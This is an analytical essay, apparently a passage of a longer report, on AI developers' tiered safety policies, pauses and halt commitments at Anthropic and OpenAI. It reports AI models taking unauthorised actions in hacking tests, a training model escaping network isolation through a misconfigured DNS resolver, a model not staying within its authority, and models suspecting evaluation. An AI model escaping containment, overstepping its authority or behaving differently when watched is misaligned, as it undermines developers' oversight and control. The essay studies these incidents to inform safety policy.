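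In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below the current threshold, a doubling of the rate of AI progress. thezvi argues that Anthropic cannot be confident in this conclusion, because METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, but thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

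If METR measured the same thing as the threshold does, its best estimate very narrowly supports Anthropic's declaration that the model was below the threshold, but the top of its range contradicts it. In May 2025, similar doubt about biology was enough for Anthropic to apply the next tier's safeguards, which it did not do this time.

Anthropic had outsiders, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It also made the filters on the public version less intrusive. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests and 60 percent fewer hacking requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the filters are just as robust, which would mean that most of the requests no longer blocked were harmless. But the models also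 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Help Net Security reports that this makes it harder for Anthropic to predict their behaviour in real use.

### Stops that no tier required

Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after Mythos 5 and other models had taken unauthorised actions during hacking tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pause at the start of September. The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Neither the pause nor the new estimate depended on a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk from misaligned models in detail.

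OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, when a research model in training got round the barriers that kept it off the internet. It exploited a misconfigured DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Monitoring systems detected this, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The company has since described a central control system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

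This second escape is also relevant to the Astra case, because it shows that a developer that upgrades its safeguards and continues can be wrong about whether the upgrade is enough. OpenAI had spent August strengthening the isolation of its training systems and restarted its largest run only when it was satisfied with them. Three weeks later, another model got out. The monitoring worked, but Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

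Then OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns. The original Astra had already reached Critical, OpenAI's highest tier for hacking, so its successor could not have triggered a higher one. OpenAI stopped the release because of the model's behaviour, which capability tiers do not measure. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date.

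On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and security first, and moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters that make the weights harder to steal.

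In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described as a "binary trigger". Nine months later it voluntarily delayed training its latest model. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers should slow down enough to develop AI safely. Because the delay is voluntary, Anthropic can decide when to end it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the delay the day it was announced, so the outcome is not yet known.

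### Crossings, near misses and stops

| Date | Model | Finding or cause | Known delay | Rule change near the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out serious help with known weapons | None | Security standard narrowed eight days earlier | Released with ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | None | Release rule rewritten three months earlier | Released with added safeguards |
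| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High for hacking | None | None known | Released with added safeguards |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged below the lower research threshold | None | Research thresholds merged two weeks later | Released, with a report on sabotage risk |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Judged below the threshold for new weapons | None | Threshold revised two weeks earlier | Released in two versions |
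| Summer 2026 | Unreleased Anthropic models | Unauthorised actions in tests; no tier involved | Several weeks for some training | None known | Pause ended |
| August–September 2026 | Astra | Critical for hacking | Two-week training pause, partly due to the Hugging Face break-in; largest run held until 28 August | Rewrite of the framework announced | Released from 3 September with limited hacking functions |
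| September 2026 | OpenAI's most capable models | Escape from network isolation; no tier involved | 11 days | None known | Training resumed on 1 October |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Did not reliably stay within its authority; no tier involved | October release shelved | None known | Held back |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical for hacking | None | Rewrite still unpublished | Launched |
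| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Judged below the thresholds for new weapons and research; the second is disputed | None | None known | Released in two versions |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's next model | Higher safety standard; no tier or incident involved | At least six weeks | None known | Training moved to January |

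## Do ladders make stopping less likely?

Critics worry that ladders train developers to keep going. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each threshold names the safeguards that allow a developer to continue.
2. The developer prepares those safeguards and makes no plans to stop.
3. Every successful upgrade leads staff, customers and investors to expect another.
4. When a model finally reaches a tier whose safeguards nobody can build, stopping is no longer a live option, so the developer weakens the rule.

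A company could act in good faith and keep every promise for years, yet still have no practice at stopping when it needs to. But even if a ladder might make stopping less likely than an enforced red line would, it might still make stopping more likely than having no policy at all.

The first step of the argument is true by definition, because every ladder names safeguards that let work continue. The second step, that upgrading safeguards becomes a habit, doesn't have to follow. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Showing that the habit forms would take evidence about how people in companies behave.

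### The argument in 2023

Oliver Habryka, a critic of AI companies, made a version of this argument soon after Anthropic published its first policy. He pointed out that Anthropic could meet the ASL-3 security requirements whenever it chose: the company "can just implement their checklist of security requirements and then go ahead". He thought "pause" should mean that a company wants to train a larger model and can't. He couldn't imagine that happening to Anthropic, although the security work would be expensive. He added that if OpenAI promised to spend a large share of its computing power on safety research while it trained its next model, calling that a promise to pause would be misleading.

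Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, replied that the safeguards had to be in place before Anthropic had an ASL-3 model, so training would have to wait if they were late. He conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment and that a lot depended on how Anthropic defined ASL-4. Habryka opened a prediction market on whether the security commitments would make Anthropic pause for at least a month. People bet on the outcome in such a market, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. The estimate was 35 percent at one point and close to zero by April 2026.

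Hubinger also argued more broadly that these policies were conditional pauses, which could win more support than an immediate pause. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably knows what should end it, so they can ask developers to write that condition into their policies. Companies would agree more readily because the strictest conditions applied only to future models, so they would give up possible profits rather than current ones. People who doubted that language models would ever become dangerous could also agree, since the conditions would never apply if they were right. Once most companies had signed up, governments could force the rest to comply.

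Hubinger expected the hardest tiers to stop companies. In his scenario, a developer whose model might be able to seize power would have to understand the model's inner workings well enough to show that it was safe. Until then, the developer could not build a larger model and would have to move money from scaling to research on understanding models. He thought even a full stop was most likely to come through thresholds whose conditions were "essentially impossible to meet".

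A supporter of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause on giant training runs, objected to the assumption that any pause would be temporary. The supporter argued that perhaps nobody would find adequate safeguards for the next generation of models, and that a company that paused "until" it believed its models were safe would still face competitive pressure to end the pause as early as possible. Another critic worried that governments would copy the policies and let developers continue until auditors could prove there was a danger.

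Hubinger's plan depended on governments turning the voluntary thresholds into law before models reached the hardest tiers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote that year that he didn't think regulation had come close to requiring a pause under any circumstances. So the companies still had to decide for themselves whether to stop.

### A simple model of the choice

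Suppose a developer's model reaches a new tier, and the developer must choose between installing the safeguards, stopping until they are ready, and breaking its promise. Rewriting the promise counts as breaking it, and might lose the developer staff, customers and the goodwill of regulators. If the safeguards already exist, upgrading is less of a burden than stopping, because a developer that stops still has to install them before it resumes.

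The developer therefore upgrades if it would lose less by upgrading than by breaking its commitment. It stops only if no upgrade is available and it would lose less by stopping than by breaking its commitment.

In this invented example, installing the safeguards costs the developer $200 million, breaking its word costs $1 billion, and each year of stopping costs $4 billion.

| Situation | Cost of keeping its word | Cost of breaking its word | What the developer does |
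|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are ready | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | Upgrades |
| Safeguards are six weeks away | $0.66 billion | $1 billion | Stops for six weeks, then upgrades |
| Safeguards are three years away | $12.2 billion | $1 billion | Breaks its word |
| Three years away, but competitors stop too, so each year costs only $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $1 billion | Stops |
| Three years away, with a $20 billion fine for continuing | $12.2 billion | $21 billion | Stops |

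With no fine and no help from competitors, this developer would keep its word for any pause shorter than about ten weeks.

The model doesn't include habits, but it still produces the pattern that critics of ladders predict. A developer might upgrade at five cheap tiers and then break its promise at the sixth simply because the sixth is expensive. That pattern alone therefore doesn't show that the ladder caused the failure.

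A ladder could still affect the costs. Each upgrade lets the developer sell a stronger model, which brings in customers and investors who would suffer from a pause. If the yearly cost of stopping doubles to $8 billion, the longest pause the developer will accept falls from ten weeks to five. But a company without a ladder would also gain customers as its models improved. The public promise, however, is the only reason that continuing without safeguards costs this developer anything, and without that promise it would not pay even for the cheap safeguards.

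Replacing the ladder with a voluntary red line makes things worse in this example. At the cheap tier, the developer could no longer upgrade. It would have to give up its future models, which would cost it far more than $1 billion, or break its word. It would break its word at the first tier instead of a later one. A red line needs a large outside penalty to work, and that penalty would also make the developer stop at the top of a ladder.

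The model omits one tempting option, which is to decide that the AI system has not reached the threshold. This may have almost no downside when the tests are ambiguous.

### How ASL-3 and ASL-4 affected Anthropic

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He describes ASL-3 as a partial success because it gave staff a difficult but achievable goal. Making a model resistant to jailbreaks takes work from many departments. Engineers have to build classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked and decide who deserves an exemption. Partners that offer the model on their own platforms have to run the same classifiers.

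Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very like its policy, because everyone knew the company had publicly committed to the goal. He is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort. He also worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew staff away from more routine security work.

ASL-4 and ASL-5 were too far out of reach to motivate people in the same way. Karnofsky saw no way to meet them in time without a long pause. He describes a choice between trying long shots that would probably waste resources and improving security gradually while hoping the company would not have to meet the full standard soon.

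Karnofsky also confirms, from inside Anthropic, that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He concludes that goals should be ambitious but achievable, just as a runner will finish a 5K faster by trying for a personal record than by trying for a world record.

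His account partly supports the critics. He says that when the next safeguards were out of reach, staff hoped they wouldn't need them instead of preparing for a pause. But the pressure on risk assessment came from the promise to pause, the part of the old policy that most resembled a red line. A voluntary red line at the same capability would probably have created more pressure, because crossing it would have meant stopping permanently.

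Karnofsky works for Anthropic, is married to its president and was defending a change he had spent a year promoting, so he is not neutral. His description of the pressure doesn't make his employer look good, which makes it more credible than his conclusion that the change was right.

### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. A company without those safeguards could comply only by waiting, so readers reasonably took the commitment as a promise to pause. Anthropic removed the language in February 2026.

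Anthropic's main public reason for withdrawing its promise to pause was that pausing alone would let less careful competitors set the pace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore withdrew the promise before it had been tested.

Karnofsky gave further reasons. He expected that if Anthropic paused while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, people would think it was deluded, and competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also thought that a company near the front of a race is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down. And he preferred to change the policy early because a last-minute change would look more like an excuse.

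Karnofsky says he never expected these policies to produce a large voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. If so, the critics are faulting ladders for missing a goal that one of their main designers never set. But Karnofsky admits that Anthropic gave people the impression that it would pause alone, and he takes some of the blame for how the policy turned out.

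Anthropic did keep some promises to delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. In version 3.4, two of these require Anthropic to delay development and release as needed, and both concern models that cross its threshold for automated research:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It must wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
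- **Every relevant competitor has strong safeguards.** Anthropic must wait until its own are at least as good overall.

Neither promise applies if competitors are close behind and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Under the cost model, it has promised to stop when it would lose least by stopping. In other cases, it "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision to its leaders.

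### Why not use the escape clause?

Anthropic's earlier policies already let the company lower its safeguards in response to less careful competitors. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment suggested a similar clause for when a developer that ignored the commitments was close to building a more capable model.

With such a clause, a developer loses less trust by continuing, because it can say that it is following its own policy. If using the clause cost the developer in the example $300 million in lost trust, instead of the $1 billion for breaking its word, it would no longer wait even two weeks for safeguards. A voluntary red line with the same clause would have the same weakness, so this problem doesn't come from having several tiers.

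METR had tried to make its proposed clause embarrassing to use by requiring the developer to admit that its work was no longer safe. But Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic had used its own clause in 2026, nobody would have been alarmed, and other developers would have learned to drop their promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

thezvi objects that version 3.0 is more permissive than the old clause. Previously, another developer had to reach a threshold first, or be about to, before Anthropic could relax its safeguards. Now Anthropic can be the first to cross, unless one of its new promises to delay applies.

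### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever the condition is about to apply. Karnofsky replies that the change was far from easy, since it took a year after he first proposed it in February 2025. Hubinger says he had claimed only that the policy made Anthropic's lines clear, not that they would never move. He now thinks people should put less faith in the original plan, because the regulation it relied on looks extremely unlikely.

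thezvi considers the change a broken promise that people had relied on, but gives Anthropic credit for announcing it before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

Another critic thought Anthropic had given up too early on persuading others. In this critic's view, when Anthropic could no longer rule out serious danger, it could have used its own commitments to demand government action or an agreement between the leading companies. The critic did not expect agreement unless Anthropic made a public sacrifice. Karnofsky expected the same sacrifice to backfire. They disagree about how policymakers would have reacted, which Anthropic never tested.

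Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and rely on the escape clause, or drop it while explaining why and adding other measures. They preferred the last option, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

They still believe the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without depending on its competitors, for example by guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models. If regulation is the only solution to the competition problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign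 harder for it.

Anthropic now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals. A little evidence suggests that such a list can motivate staff without the threat of a pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them through its bug bounty programme. But Anthropic chose the goal, had moderate confidence that it could succeed and judged the result itself. Completing a research project early is also weak evidence that the company would hold back a valuable model.

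### What can the record show?

Anthropic and OpenAI had announced four new tiers by September 2026, and at each one they upgraded their safeguards and continued. Critics of ladders predicted this, but the cost model also predicts it without assuming any habit, because the companies could build the required safeguards in time. A better test would be a tier whose safeguards were years away, but Anthropic removed its promise to stop before it reached one.

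OpenAI's Astra model came closer to a real test because the safeguards for the Critical level were not ready in advance. The delay of a few weeks resembles the six-week row in the table, though the Hugging Face break-in also contributed.

The timing of Anthropic's decision counts against the idea that successful upgrades made stopping unthinkable. Karnofsky began to argue for removing the implied pause in February 2025, three months before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which was its first upgrade of this kind. He may have been reacting to the preparations for that upgrade, but he already believed before they began that companies should not slow down alone.

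Competition explains his position more directly, and it is also the reason Anthropic gives. If competition is the main obstacle, developers would become more willing to stop when their competitors slow down or fall behind, whereas if upgrading has become a habit, they would resist stopping even then. Testing this properly would require similar companies with and without ladders, or a company working under an enforced red line. No such comparison exists, since the leading developers mostly copied each other's frameworks and compete in the same market.

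The voluntary stops of 2026 count against the strongest version of the charge. Both companies paused some training after upgrading at least once, which shows that stopping was still an option. But the pauses that have ended lasted only weeks, so they do not show whether either company would accept one lasting years.

Anthropic's delay in November stands out among these stops because no incident or threshold forced it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait could give staff regular practice at stopping, which they don't get from a ladder if the safeguards are always ready.

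Scripps News reports that Amodei called the resulting delays costly. But Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, jumped on the news. The jump suggests that a short pause is less damaging than a company might fear, though one day's trading can't establish what a delay costs, and investors might react very differently to a year-long pause.

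Amodei plans to review Anthropic's progress in January and extend the delay if he isn't satisfied, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January. If Anthropic extends the delay while a competitor pulls ahead, it will have accepted the kind of disadvantage that Karnofsky said no scaling policy would lead a frontier company to accept alone. Even then, the ladder would explain little of the decision, because Anthropic's policy didn't require the delay.

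## Can a ladder end in a halt?

A ladder can end in a halt threshold, a top tier at which development must stop, either permanently or until a condition outside the developer's control is met. The tiers below it still call for progressively stronger safeguards. The Asilomar scientists put a list of deferred experiments above their highest level of containment, and Britain's workplace safety regulator tells operators whose risk exceeds its upper limit to reduce the risk or stop.

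The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have written for their most dangerous models are conditional pauses, though they sound like halts. Under each of them, the company itself decides when the stop is over.

| Rule | When it applies | What ends the stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A model scores "critical" even with its safeguards | Safeguards that bring the score down to "high" | Company leadership; the board may reverse the decision |
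| OpenAI, 2025 | A model reaches Critical | OpenAI specifies safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, and puts them in place | Company leadership; a board committee oversees it |
| Anthropic, 2026, when clearly ahead | A model crosses the threshold for automated research, or is about to, and no competitor is close | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or the loss of the lead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
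| Anthropic, 2026, when competitors are careful | A model crosses the same threshold, and every relevant competitor has strong safeguards | Safeguards at least as good as theirs | The same two people |

### OpenAI's 2023 limit on further development

Under its first framework, OpenAI could keep training a "critical" model as long as safeguards brought the model's score down to "high". OpenAI had to have those safeguards ready by the time a model reached "critical", and it planned to forecast when that would happen. If the forecasts were right and the safeguards were ready in time, training would never have to stop.

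OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that such a model would not begin critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. Three months earlier, Anthropic had warned that developers generally could not yet produce positive evidence that a model was safe, so this condition was harder to meet than the others and the most likely to cause a long stop.

The rule covered only work that made models more capable, so "safety-enhancing" development could continue. That exemption is sensible, because a company has to study a dangerous model to make it safer. But some work makes a model both safer and more capable. Training a model to follow complicated instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to exceed its authority, but also more useful to an attacker. Someone would have to classify each project, and OpenAI's own staff would be the obvious choice.

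OpenAI's leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group, which assessed the evidence and recommended what to do. Leadership could also decide without the group. The framework described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary.

Safety drills are an easy way to practise stopping. The group was supposed to call for one at least once a year, so that staff could practise for emergencies and test their responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

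### "Halt further development"

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reaches Critical for any of the three dangers covered, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read alone, this condition would let OpenAI end the halt just by specifying them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promised that its safeguards would sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so it would have to build them too, but both conditions are still under its control.

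The halt was also a placeholder. It would matter only if a model reached Critical before OpenAI updated the framework, as Astra did in 2026.

OpenAI responded by tightening its security and then releasing the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) introduced as the most capable the company had broadly deployed. In practice, reaching the top tier led to one more upgrade rather than a halt. OpenAI still kept to its rule if safeguards designed for one model count as a specified standard, because the wording doesn't require a general standard or an outsider's approval.

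The 2023 and 2025 versions also put the stop in different places:

- **Hacking.** In 2023, a "critical" model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In 2025, it had to do so in many well-defended critical systems, which is an easier test to meet.
- **Biology.** In 2023, a model was also "critical" if it could enable anyone at all to create a known threat. OpenAI removed this route in 2025. The fourth Heron in the earlier example, which could do exactly that, would now be only High, and its developer could continue.
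- **Autonomy.** In 2023, a model was "critical" if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with little human instruction. In 2025, OpenAI moved this danger to its list of research topics, where the planned response is to turn it into a full category later.

OpenAI lowered its threshold for halting for hacking and raised it for biology. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called even the lower hacking threshold "extremely high", but Astra reached it within 17 months.

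OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors also applies at the Critical level. A competitor's careless release could therefore shorten the halt by reducing the safeguards OpenAI needs to end it.

### Anthropic's promises to delay

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those past its threshold for automated research. Because the promises also depend on what competitors are doing, Anthropic might have to delay a model in one year but not the same model in the next.

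Under the first promise, Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no competitor is close before it starts the delay, but it can end the delay just by changing its opinion about its lead.

A delay also uses up the lead that justifies it. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead, regards a lead of less than three months as insignificant, and needs a year to build the safeguards. If its competitors keep working at the same pace, Anthropic waits six months, loses its significant lead, and may then continue without the safeguards. The promise would still have allowed six months of safety work, but the delay would end before the safeguards were finished.

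The second promise applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards, so one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either situation. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret, so this difficulty may be permanent.

Anthropic would have to make a demanding argument. For automated research, it recommends that a developer show that even groups backed by leading states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The developer should also show that malicious insiders could not use the model to cause one, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own. Anthropic expects this to require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO".

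Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what development may follow from it. Both have a conflict of interest if the assessment's argument is weak, because rejecting it would stop their company's most valuable work.

### What would make a halt work?

A developer would first need a test that its model can fail. Anthropic's threshold for automated research compares the current rate of progress with the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If progress has doubled, staff must judge whether it is plausible that automation, rather than extra employees or computing power, substantially caused the increase. "Plausible" is a suitably cautious standard, but the people applying it know the consequences of their answer, and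 they will usually have another explanation available because AI companies keep hiring staff and buying chips.

OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence would use perplexity scores alongside other tests, but perplexity may be the wrong thing to measure. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning an attack with no change in its score. OpenAI has published its own models' scores over time, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code.

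A better arrangement would have an outside body choose the tests and pass marks before training starts, and run the tests itself. That body would also have to decide in advance whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a failure.

The rule also has to specify what must stop, because "development" covers many separate activities. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide separately which kinds of training and testing to stop, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved projects to more secure systems.

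The right scope for a halt depends on the danger. If customers might misuse a model, stopping its release may be enough. If thieves might steal the weights, the company may have to stop making more capable models until its security improves. If the model could automate AI research, the halt has to cover internal use, because the company's own researchers could use an unreleased model to build its successor.

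Someone other than the developer should then decide when work may resume. Anthropic already has part of what this requires. When one of its Risk Reports covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must examine a nearly complete version. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days, including any disagreement with the report's main claims.

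The reviewers have no power to stop Anthropic, though they can embarrass it. Requiring their consent before work resumes would take only a short amendment and would have a very large effect. It would also put great pressure on the reviewers, and Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations do this kind of review.

Even a well-written commitment to halt gives little protection if the company can rewrite it when it applies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It amended version 3.0 four times between February and July 2026, and two of those amendments changed the definition of automated research, on which both promises to delay depend.

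A notice period for weakening a standard would help. If OpenAI had been bound by a 90-day rule on 7 August, when it first announced that Astra might be Critical, any weaker standard it proposed that day could not have applied until 5 November. A company could also promise to judge each model by the rules in force when its training began.

Freezing a policy is also risky, because early definitions are often bad. Anthropic's first wording of its merged research threshold was ambiguous, and keeping it would have helped nobody. One compromise is to let developers tighten a rule immediately but require a delay before they loosen one. People would still argue about which changes loosen a rule. Anthropic's July clarification of the same threshold, for example, made a crossing less likely in one situation, but the company could reasonably call it a correction.

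### The case against a cap

Developers may not know where to set the top level of the ladder. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached "critical" for hacking under its 2025 definition. Under the 2023 definition, Astra would not clearly have reached that level, because finding flaws in one browser and one operating system is very far from finding them in all software. Whether the model triggered a halt could therefore depend on which year's definition applied.

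This objection is stronger against a permanent halt than a temporary one. A company that draws the line too low is delayed if an outside body can permit it to resume, but must give up the technology if nobody can lift the halt.

Another way to avoid the problem is to make stopping the default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rule would apply whatever the model can do, so it doesn't need a definition of the top tier. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. If a developer approves its own documents, it also still decides for itself whether to stop.

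Halting development can also withhold benefits. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is as useful to the people who repair the software as to those who attack it. If developers halt all work on such models, defenders lose a useful tool, while criminals may get similar abilities elsewhere.

The most common objection, which Anthropic makes, is that if one developer halts alone, less careful developers will take the lead. Whether a lone halt makes the world more dangerous depends on how much the leading developer can influence the companies behind it.

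Suppose a leading developer's next model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a less careful competitor will build a similar model nine months later with a 6 percent chance. If the leader goes ahead and this doesn't affect the competitor, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7.9 percent. If the leader halts, the competitor takes the lead, but the chance falls to 6 percent and the world has nine more months to prepare.

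Going ahead is safer only if it also makes the competitor's model safer, for example if the leader shares better safeguards or persuades the government to require them. The leader would have to cut the competitor's risk by about a third, from 6 percent to about 4.1 percent, to make up for the risk from its own model. It would have to cut the risk further to make up for the lost nine months as well. These numbers change if the leader's halt makes the competitor hurry and take more risks, or if the leader's work gives the competitor a shortcut.

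Nobody knows the real figures, but a company that uses this argument to avoid a halt should explain how, and by how much, its lead will make its competitors safer. Anthropic requires something close to this of itself. If it decides to proceed partly because competitors would impose the risks anyway, its Risk Report must cover the benefits of staying at the frontier and the steps it took to encourage regulation.

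### Halts that companies do not control

Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are good enough. If national regulators do this, the company wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers don't seek out the weakest. Until then, it suggests that auditors and standards bodies could play a similar role under voluntary arrangements. If developers may not proceed without such a body's approval, it can in effect impose a halt by rejecting their safety arguments.

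*People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on superintelligence. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment, as A News reported. This comes closer to accepting a permanent halt than anything in OpenAI's frameworks. But it is a statement about how to build superintelligence, and a company that believed it had kept people in control could go ahead.

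The two leaders also argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded what people can understand. If they are right, better alignment would not be enough to pass every limit, and a ladder would need a cap. They think society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass people, but they did not specify what role governments would have. According to InfoCom, Amodei had presented legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development a few hours earlier.

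A government could fill gaps in the company rules by deciding when a developer may resume, under a law that the developer's board could not amend. It could also stop several competitors within its borders at once, which would remove much of the case there against one developer halting alone. Stopping competitors abroad would require other governments to act as well. The nearest proposal, the Finnish and Norwegian call for states to convene when models cross certain thresholds, doesn't commit them to stopping any developer.

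## Do named levels give developers, regulators and the public a common language?

A named level is useful shorthand if everyone means the same thing by it. A customer told that a model has ASL-3 protection could tell how the developer treats that model. A regulator could cite the level instead of writing its own list of controls, and anyone could use it to compare companies. Anthropic hoped for something like this in 2025, when it wrote that its approach to risk should be "exportable" to other companies and perhaps to regulation.

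The names have worked better within a company than between companies. RAND's security levels, which no AI developer controls, come closest to a common language, but they cover only the theft of model weights.

### Do ASL-3 and High mean the same thing?

ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, while OpenAI's High is a level of capability. A fair comparison therefore has to match the capabilities that trigger ASL-3 with those that count as High, and then the safeguards. The table compares Anthropic's policy from May 2025, when the company first applied ASL-3, with OpenAI's framework from April 2025.

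| | ASL-3 | High |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps with weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | People with a basic relevant technical background |
| Kinds of weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known chemical and biological threats |
| What they can do with its help | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | Create the threat |
| Hacking | No threshold | Has its own threshold |
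| AI research | The model can replace an entry-level remote researcher (security standard only) | The model is worth a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |
| Thieves that security must stop | Most non-state groups, and state hackers who use untargeted methods | Not specified |
| Protection against misuse | Attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

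A model that can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen would probably meet the descriptions of both High at OpenAI and ASL-3 at Anthropic. A model whose only dangerous skill is hacking could be High at OpenAI but remain at ASL-2 under Anthropic's policy. A model that could help the same graduate build a radiological weapon would need ASL-3 safeguards at Anthropic but wouldn't reach any OpenAI tier.

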